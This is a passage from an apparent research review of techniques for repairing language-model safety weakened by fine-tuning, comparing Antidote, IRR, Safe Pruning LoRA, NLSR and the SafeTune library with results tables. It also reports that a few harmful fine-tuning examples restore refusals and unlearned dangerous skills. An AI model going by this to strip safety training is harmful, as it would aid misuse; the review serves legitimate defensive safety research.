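Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the ability to write harmful answers. Some of these answers had the right format but little usable content, such as a plan for a fake-review tool that stopped after the description. Even so, most of the knowledge behind the answers remained.

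Methods designed to erase knowledge have the same problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment with RMU, which trains a model to scramble its hidden states on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning the model on as few as 10 examples unrelated to those topics restored most of the dangerous abilities.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested removal on harmless stand-ins, including geography facts and programming in Perl. Two models trained to refuse geography questions refused all 159 test questions, none of which were in their training data. Direct questions alone would have hidden how much the models still knew. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about a list of possible answers that included the right one, the models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

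In all five runs, editing a single layer removed about half of the Perl skill without much damage to Python or Bash. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost skill every time. Editing all the layers removed more but was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Four methods that first located the relevant weights or features gave no clear advantage over untargeted edits.

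These results don't contradict those of Orgad and colleagues, since facts and programming are ordinary abilities, and Orgad and colleagues' method couldn't isolate factual knowledge either. Proud and Fram also found that the format a model is saved in can distort a recovery test. After their gentlest retraining, rounding the weights to 16 bits, the format developers usually use to release models, erased 82% of the recovered Perl skill. With larger training steps, nearly all of the recovered skill survived rounding.

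## Pruning a model after fine-tuning has weakened it

Developers may not discover that fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety until they test the finished weights. *SLDR* (2026) groups the repairs available at that point into four types: restoring safety-related weights, rolling back or pruning weights, retraining on a little safety data, and intervening while the model runs. Retraining is a strong alternative to pruning, because Guo and colleagues restored refusal after benign fine-tuning by training on only 10 to 50 safety examples.

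### Removing the weights most active on harmful answers

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) ran the fine-tuned model on 2,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, computed every weight's Wanda score, and set the highest-scoring weights to zero, instead of the lowest-scoring ones as Wanda usually does. The whole procedure took about two and a half minutes.

Antidote, which prunes the model after fine-tuning, was expected to work whatever the learning rate or number of epochs. Earlier defences mostly acted before or during fine-tuning and tried to keep the model from moving away from its aligned state. They can fail at a higher learning rate or with more epochs because the model moves too far, yet it may need those settings to learn its task. Antidote uses only the finished weights, so in principle it shouldn't matter how they became harmful.

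To test this, Huang and colleagues used 5,000 safety examples to train the base version of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on a mix of 80% grade-school maths problems and 20% harmful examples. The harmful score is the share of answers to 1,000 harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe. For comparison, they included Lisa, a defence that alternates between safety data and task data during fine-tuning.

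| Learning rate | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Lisa | Harmful score, Antidote | Maths accuracy, no defence | Maths accuracy, Antidote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | 52.8% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.000001 | 70.3% | 55.0% | 61.8% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| 0.00001 | 80.1% | 64.4% | 65.6% | 23.1% | 17.5% |
| 0.0001 | 77.8% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 21.9% | 16.1% |
| 0.001 | 79.8% | 77.3% | 68.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% |

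At the highest learning rate, Antidote's harmful score was 11 points lower than the score with no defence and 8.5 points lower than Lisa's. Antidote was less sensitive to the learning rate, but its score still rose by 15 points over the whole range.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls Antidote "consistently stable". That description better fits the test that varied the number of epochs, where Antidote's harmful score stayed between 61.5% and 66.8% from 1 to 40 epochs. But the score with no defence also varied little, between 76.5% and 79.9%, so this was an easy test of stability.

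The repair also made the model worse at maths. After 40 epochs, accuracy was 24.6% without Antidote and 13.9% with it. That loss of 10.7 points is larger than the maximum of 1.83 points that Huang and colleagues give in their introduction.

Antidote's only test on benign data showed no benefit. After the model trained on a clean dataset for labelling sentences as positive or negative, its harmful score was 52.3% without Antidote and 52.9% with it. This training may not have weakened the model's safety. At the lowest learning rate in the paper's table, the model had learned almost no maths and scored 52.8%, so it probably complied with about half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. The test therefore can't show whether Antidote would repair a well-aligned model that benign data had weakened.

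It is also doubtful that Antidote finds weights specific to harm. On mixed data, the average harmful score was 67.4% when the weights were scored on harmful examples and 68.5% when they were scored on harmless task examples. In another test, the harmful score was 69.3% after pruning with 1,000 harmful examples and 72.1% after removing the largest weights, which requires no examples. If the unpruned model scored 79.4%, as in the main experiment, removing the largest weights achieved nearly three quarters of the reduction that pruning with harmful examples did.

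Wei and colleagues found that removing the weights with the highest refusal scores wrecked Llama 2 unless they first excluded the weights that were important to the model in general. Antidote makes no such exclusion, so some of its effect may come from general damage to the model. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes Antidote's corrective power as limited.

### Undoing only the changes from fine-tuning

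Setting a weight to zero also removes whatever it contributed before fine-tuning. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by pruning delta parameters, the differences between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones. Removing a delta parameter returns the weight to its original value.

Their method, IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), first needs a *safety vector*. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the aligned model on 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the aligned model's. For each weight, the result shows which way to move from harmful towards safe. With δᵢ for the change that fine-tuning made to weight i and sᵢ for the matching entry of the safety vector, the change is a candidate for removal if

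δᵢ × sᵢ ≤ 0,

which usually means that fine-tuning moved the weight in the unsafe direction. IRR ranks the candidates by how much each weight matters for refusing:

importance of weight i = average over harmful requests of (gradient of log p(refusal) for weight i)².

These are the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix that Guo and colleagues used to study refusal. IRR computes them on the original aligned model and undoes the changes to the highest-ranked candidates.

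Here is an invented example with four weights, where IRR removes half of the candidates.

| Weight | Original | Fine-tuned | Change | Safety vector | Importance | After IRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.50 | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.50 |
| b | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 8 | −0.24 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 2 | 0.27 |
| d | 0.80 | 0.77 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 5 | 0.77 |

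Only a and c moved against the safety vector, and a matters more for refusing, so IRR subtracts the change of −0.08 from a, which restores its original value of 0.50. Ordinary pruning would set a to 0, a change five times as large as the one fine-tuning made.

Undoing changes can also erase some of what the model learned about its task. In the recalibration step, IRR adjusts the weights it didn't reset to keep each layer's output on task examples as close as possible to what it was before the reset. For instance, if weights a and b always received the same input on those examples, adding to b the −0.08 that was removed from a would keep the output the same. Leaving this step out made the models slightly worse at their tasks.

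The main experiments used only benign data. Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems, on code, and on Chinese instructions mixed with 50,000 English ones. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated unsafe. RESTA is an earlier repair method that adds the safety vector to every weight.

| Training data | Repair | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Task score |
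| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | None | 19.9% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| Maths | RESTA | 0.7% | 23.0% | 41.9% |
| Maths | IRR | 0.4% | 20.4% | 42.9% |
| Code | None | 30.0% | 72.6% | 19.0% |
| Code | RESTA | 1.2% | 21.4% | 14.9% |
| Code | IRR | 1.0% | 18.9% | 19.0% |
| Chinese | None | 10.0% | 43.8% | 36.9% |
| Chinese | RESTA | 1.2% | 11.1% | 33.0% |
| Chinese | IRR | 1.2% | 14.7% | 37.1% |

The original model gave unsafe answers to almost none of the plain requests and to 17.0% of the jailbreaks. IRR therefore restored nearly all of the lost safety with almost no loss of task performance. This is much stronger evidence about benign fine-tuning than anything in the Antidote experiments. When the researchers chose the changes to remove at random, the models usually lost much more task performance for the same gain in safety.

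The main weakness is that Wu and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal. Maths problems and programming tasks rarely sound dangerous, so a repaired model could keep its task score while refusing many harmless questions about medicines or security.

They also tested IRR on mixed data, adding 1,000 harmful examples to the maths problems and training with LoRA. IRR again improved safety while keeping more task performance than RESTA. For this test they added a version that undoes all the changes that moved against the safety vector, then continues removing other changes. Their decision to add it suggests that the ordinary rule might leave some harm behind when the training data are openly harmful.

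### Removing whole LoRA layers

LoRA stores the changes from fine-tuning separately from the original weights, so a developer can undo them one layer at a time. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) removed the changes from the layers where they fitted least well with the model's earlier safety training.

To find them, the researchers used the alignment update that Ponkshe and colleagues also studied, the difference M between the aligned and base models' weights in each layer. They projected LoRA's change Δ onto the directions of M with P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ. The distance for each layer is

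d = ‖Δ − PΔ‖,

the size of the part that lies outside those directions. The final score rescales this distance:

score = (range of d / interquartile range of d) × (d − average d).

The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The method removes LoRA's changes from the ten highest-scoring layers.

In a small example, three layers have two weights each and the alignment direction is the first weight, so P keeps the first number and sets the second to zero.

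| Layer | LoRA's change | Part along the alignment direction | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, 0) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) | 0.5 |

If the method removes two layers, it removes the changes to layers 2 and 3. Layer 2 goes from (0.6, 0.6) back to its original weights of (0.5, 0.2). Layer 3 changed in the same direction as layer 1 but five times as far, and the method removes its change only because of the size. The rescaling can't correct this because the average and the two ranges are the same for every layer, so the layers with the largest distances always get the highest scores.

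The published projection P has a more basic problem. The attention matrices in Llama 2 7B are square, and if a square matrix M has an inverse, P leaves every change as it was, so all the distances would be zero. The experiments probably used an approximation instead.

After ordinary LoRA training on benign Alpaca data, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate, measured with refusal keywords, was 25.2%. Pruning brought it down to 4.6%, compared with 7.4% for SafeLoRA, which replaces some of LoRA's changes with their projections. Pruning didn't reduce the quality of answers on Alpaca, as measured by word overlap with the reference answers (25.0%, against 24.6% without pruning).

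These numbers deserve some caution because Ao and colleagues also report an average harmfulness of 0.79 for the pruned model, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. They list the original Llama 2's ASR as 5.2% in one experiment and 15.5% in another, so it's hard to say what ASR would count as a full repair.

The other experiments used mixed data. After training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, pruning lowered the ASR from 25.3% to 6.9% for Llama 2, from 23.5% to 8.9% for Llama 3 8B, and from 70.5% to 25.6% for Gemma 7B. With 1,000 Alpaca examples instead of the summaries, Llama 2's ASR fell from 80.8% to 7.2%.

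The researchers also report that pruned models answered about 12% faster than the original model. Removing part of LoRA can't make a model smaller than it was before LoRA, so the speedup more likely came from shorter answers.

### Restoring weights from a safer model

A repair can also replace damaged weights with better ones. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an exaggeratedly safe version of the aligned model and copied some of its weights into the fine-tuned model.

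They started with two sets of LoRA weights, one from supervised training on safe answers (W₀) and a safer one from further training on preferred and rejected answers (Wₐ). The reference model continues in the same direction:

W_ref = Wₐ + 0.9 × (Wₐ − W₀).

If a weight was 0.20 after the first stage and 0.30 after the second, its reference value is 0.39. Suppose fine-tuning then lowers the weight to −0.05. NLSR would set it to 0.39, whereas pruning would set it to 0 and undoing the change would restore it to 0.30.

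NLSR copies only some weights. It selects the 20% of LoRA weights that seem to matter most for safe answers and compares them, layer by layer, between the fine-tuned and reference models. It then picks layers to repair at random, with the least similar layers more likely to be chosen. NLSR's term for the selected weights is "safety neurons", although they are individual entries in LoRA's matrices.

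Most tests used 1,000 training examples, 5% of them harmful. For Llama 3 8B, NLSR lowered the share of harmful answers from 56.6% to 20.4% after training on sentiment labels, from 55.7% to 19.7% after news classification and from 53.2% to 15.4% after maths. Maths accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%, and news accuracy fell by one point.

Both the choice of weights and the reference model contributed. In the sentiment test, replacing randomly chosen weights lowered the harmful share only to 46.1%, and choosing them with Wanda lowered it to 31.4%. Without the extrapolation, the repaired maths model gave harmful answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 25.1% with it. (The paper doesn't explain why this is higher than the 15.4% in its main results.)

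NLSR's repair doesn't seem to need a stable set of safety weights. Li, Su and colleagues found that its search in Mistral 7B selected almost entirely different weights when they changed the dataset. Yet in Yi and colleagues' tests, NLSR still lowered the share of Mistral's responses that were harmful from 53.1% to 18.4%. Many different sets of weights from a safer model may help somewhat.

There is much less evidence on benign data. Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on clean data and found that this weakened safety less than mixed data did. They report that the repair brought Mistral's harmful share below 10%, but the text gives no exact figures for the other models or for Mistral before the repair. The result is consistent with NLSR repairing damage from benign data, but it doesn't show how much of that damage was removed.

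### Comparing repairs under the same conditions

Each of these methods did well in its developers' own tests, but those tests used different models, data and judges. *SafeTune* is a software library meant to make such methods comparable. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the library and tests a selection of repairs on models fine-tuned only on benign data.

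They trained four models with LoRA for one epoch and measured average refusal on seven sets of harmful requests. Refusal fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Maths training lowered it by at most 5.6 points, and Dolly lowered it by between 26 and 44. Code lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3 4B and by 64.5 in Llama 3.2 3B, so the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of how much repair a model needs.

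The table shows how often the models refused after three kinds of repair, so a higher rate is safer. Task arithmetic adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights. SafeGrad repeats the fine-tuning with a safety constraint, and NPO trains the fine-tuned model not to give harmful answers. Both SafeGrad and NPO require gradient updates.

| Model and training data | Original model | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
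| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic takes seconds and was enough when the damage was slight. After greater damage, it restored most of the lost refusals, but methods that retrain the model did better. Some repaired models refused far more often than the originals, which could mean that they also refuse harmless requests. *SafeTune* includes a separate test for over-refusal, but the published comparison doesn't report its results.

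Seth and colleagues ran a closer test of repairs that edit only the weights, using Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on 8,000 medical consultations. They adjusted the strength of each repair separately.

| Version | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Medical accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
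| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge, which moves the weights towards a safer model only in layers that have drifted, did best and kept the model's medical accuracy, but it recovered only about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench. RESTA, which had restored almost all of Llama 2's safety in the IRR study, hardly helped here and lowered medical accuracy by four points.

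SafeLoRA's results differ even more between studies. It cut maths accuracy from 43.1% to 22.6% in the IRR experiments and from 51.0% to 27.2% in the NLSR experiments. In *SafeTune*'s test on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was about nine points higher with SafeLoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning. The models and training settings differed, so these results could all be correct, but they show that a competitor's test can reveal little about a repair. Another method, SCRUB, reduced maths accuracy to zero.

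This comparison doesn't settle how well the pruning methods work. *SafeTune* includes versions of Antidote and NLSR, but Seth and colleagues published no separate scores for either, and their list of representative methods contains neither IRR nor Safe Pruning LoRA. They checked their code against the original descriptions, and against released code where they could, but didn't report rerunning the original experiments to confirm the published numbers. Each of their results comes from a single run.

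General tests of refusal can miss damage that matters for a particular job. In another case, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. Repairing the weights raised the rate to 93.5%. But fine-tuning had also raised the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as religion or sex, from 66.7% to 95.8%, and the repair lowered it only to 91.7%.

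### How much to remove

Every method requires choosing how much to prune or restore. In tests of Antidote on Llama 2 with mixed sentiment data, removing more weights made the model safer but eventually ruined it for the task.

| Weights removed | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 73.6% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 68.7% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 64.6% | 93.4% |
| 15% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 57.0% | 80.1% |

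Raising the pruned fraction from 15% to 25% lowered the harmful score by only 2 points but accuracy by 11. The recommended fraction is also unclear, because Huang and colleagues give 20% as their default, but their main result on this task exactly matches the 10% row.

IRR seems easier to set, at least after maths training. Wu and colleagues tried ten removal fractions between 10% and 100% of the candidate changes. On average, the model gave safe answers to about 99% of plain requests and solved about 42% of the maths problems, almost as many as before the repair. But in the main results, they removed 60% of the candidates for maths, 10% for code and 80% for Chinese. With LoRA on Llama 3, they removed only 1% to 5%. A developer with a new task would have to test both safety and task performance at several fractions.

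Removing more LoRA layers didn't steadily improve safety either. In Ao and colleagues' dialogue test, Llama 2's attack success rate was 7.9% with five layers removed, 6.9% with ten and 8.6% with 20. Removing every layer would restore the original model, whose rate was 5.2%, so the rise at 20 layers is probably noise or an effect of combining changes that the model had learned together.

A repair that is too strong can also make a model less safe. In the medical case, task arithmetic at a fifth of full strength raised refusals on HarmBench to 72.0%. At full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

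### The examples a repair requires

Antidote and IRR both need harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which a company that fine-tunes a model on recipes is unlikely to have. Such pairs are easy to get from public collections, but a repair built on one collection may fail on other kinds of harm. Huang and colleagues took their harmful reference examples, harmful training data and test requests from the same collection, BeaverTails, so their results may overstate how well the repair works on other data. Wu and colleagues also took their reference examples from BeaverTails but tested IRR on three other benchmarks. A second safety vector, trained on another 1,000 BeaverTails examples, worked about as well.

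Safe Pruning LoRA needs no harmful examples. It uses only the base and aligned versions of the model, which some developers release together. NLSR needs a safer reference model, which Yi and colleagues trained partly on 2,000 pairs of harmless and harmful answers. When they trained the reference model with supervised safety training alone, the repair lowered the share of harmful answers only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

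Retraining on a few refusals requires no harmful answers, and *Safety at One Shot* proposes using a single, carefully chosen example. None of the experiments on Antidote, IRR, Safe Pruning LoRA or NLSR compared the method with this kind of retraining, so it is unclear whether pruning a weakened model is ever the better choice.
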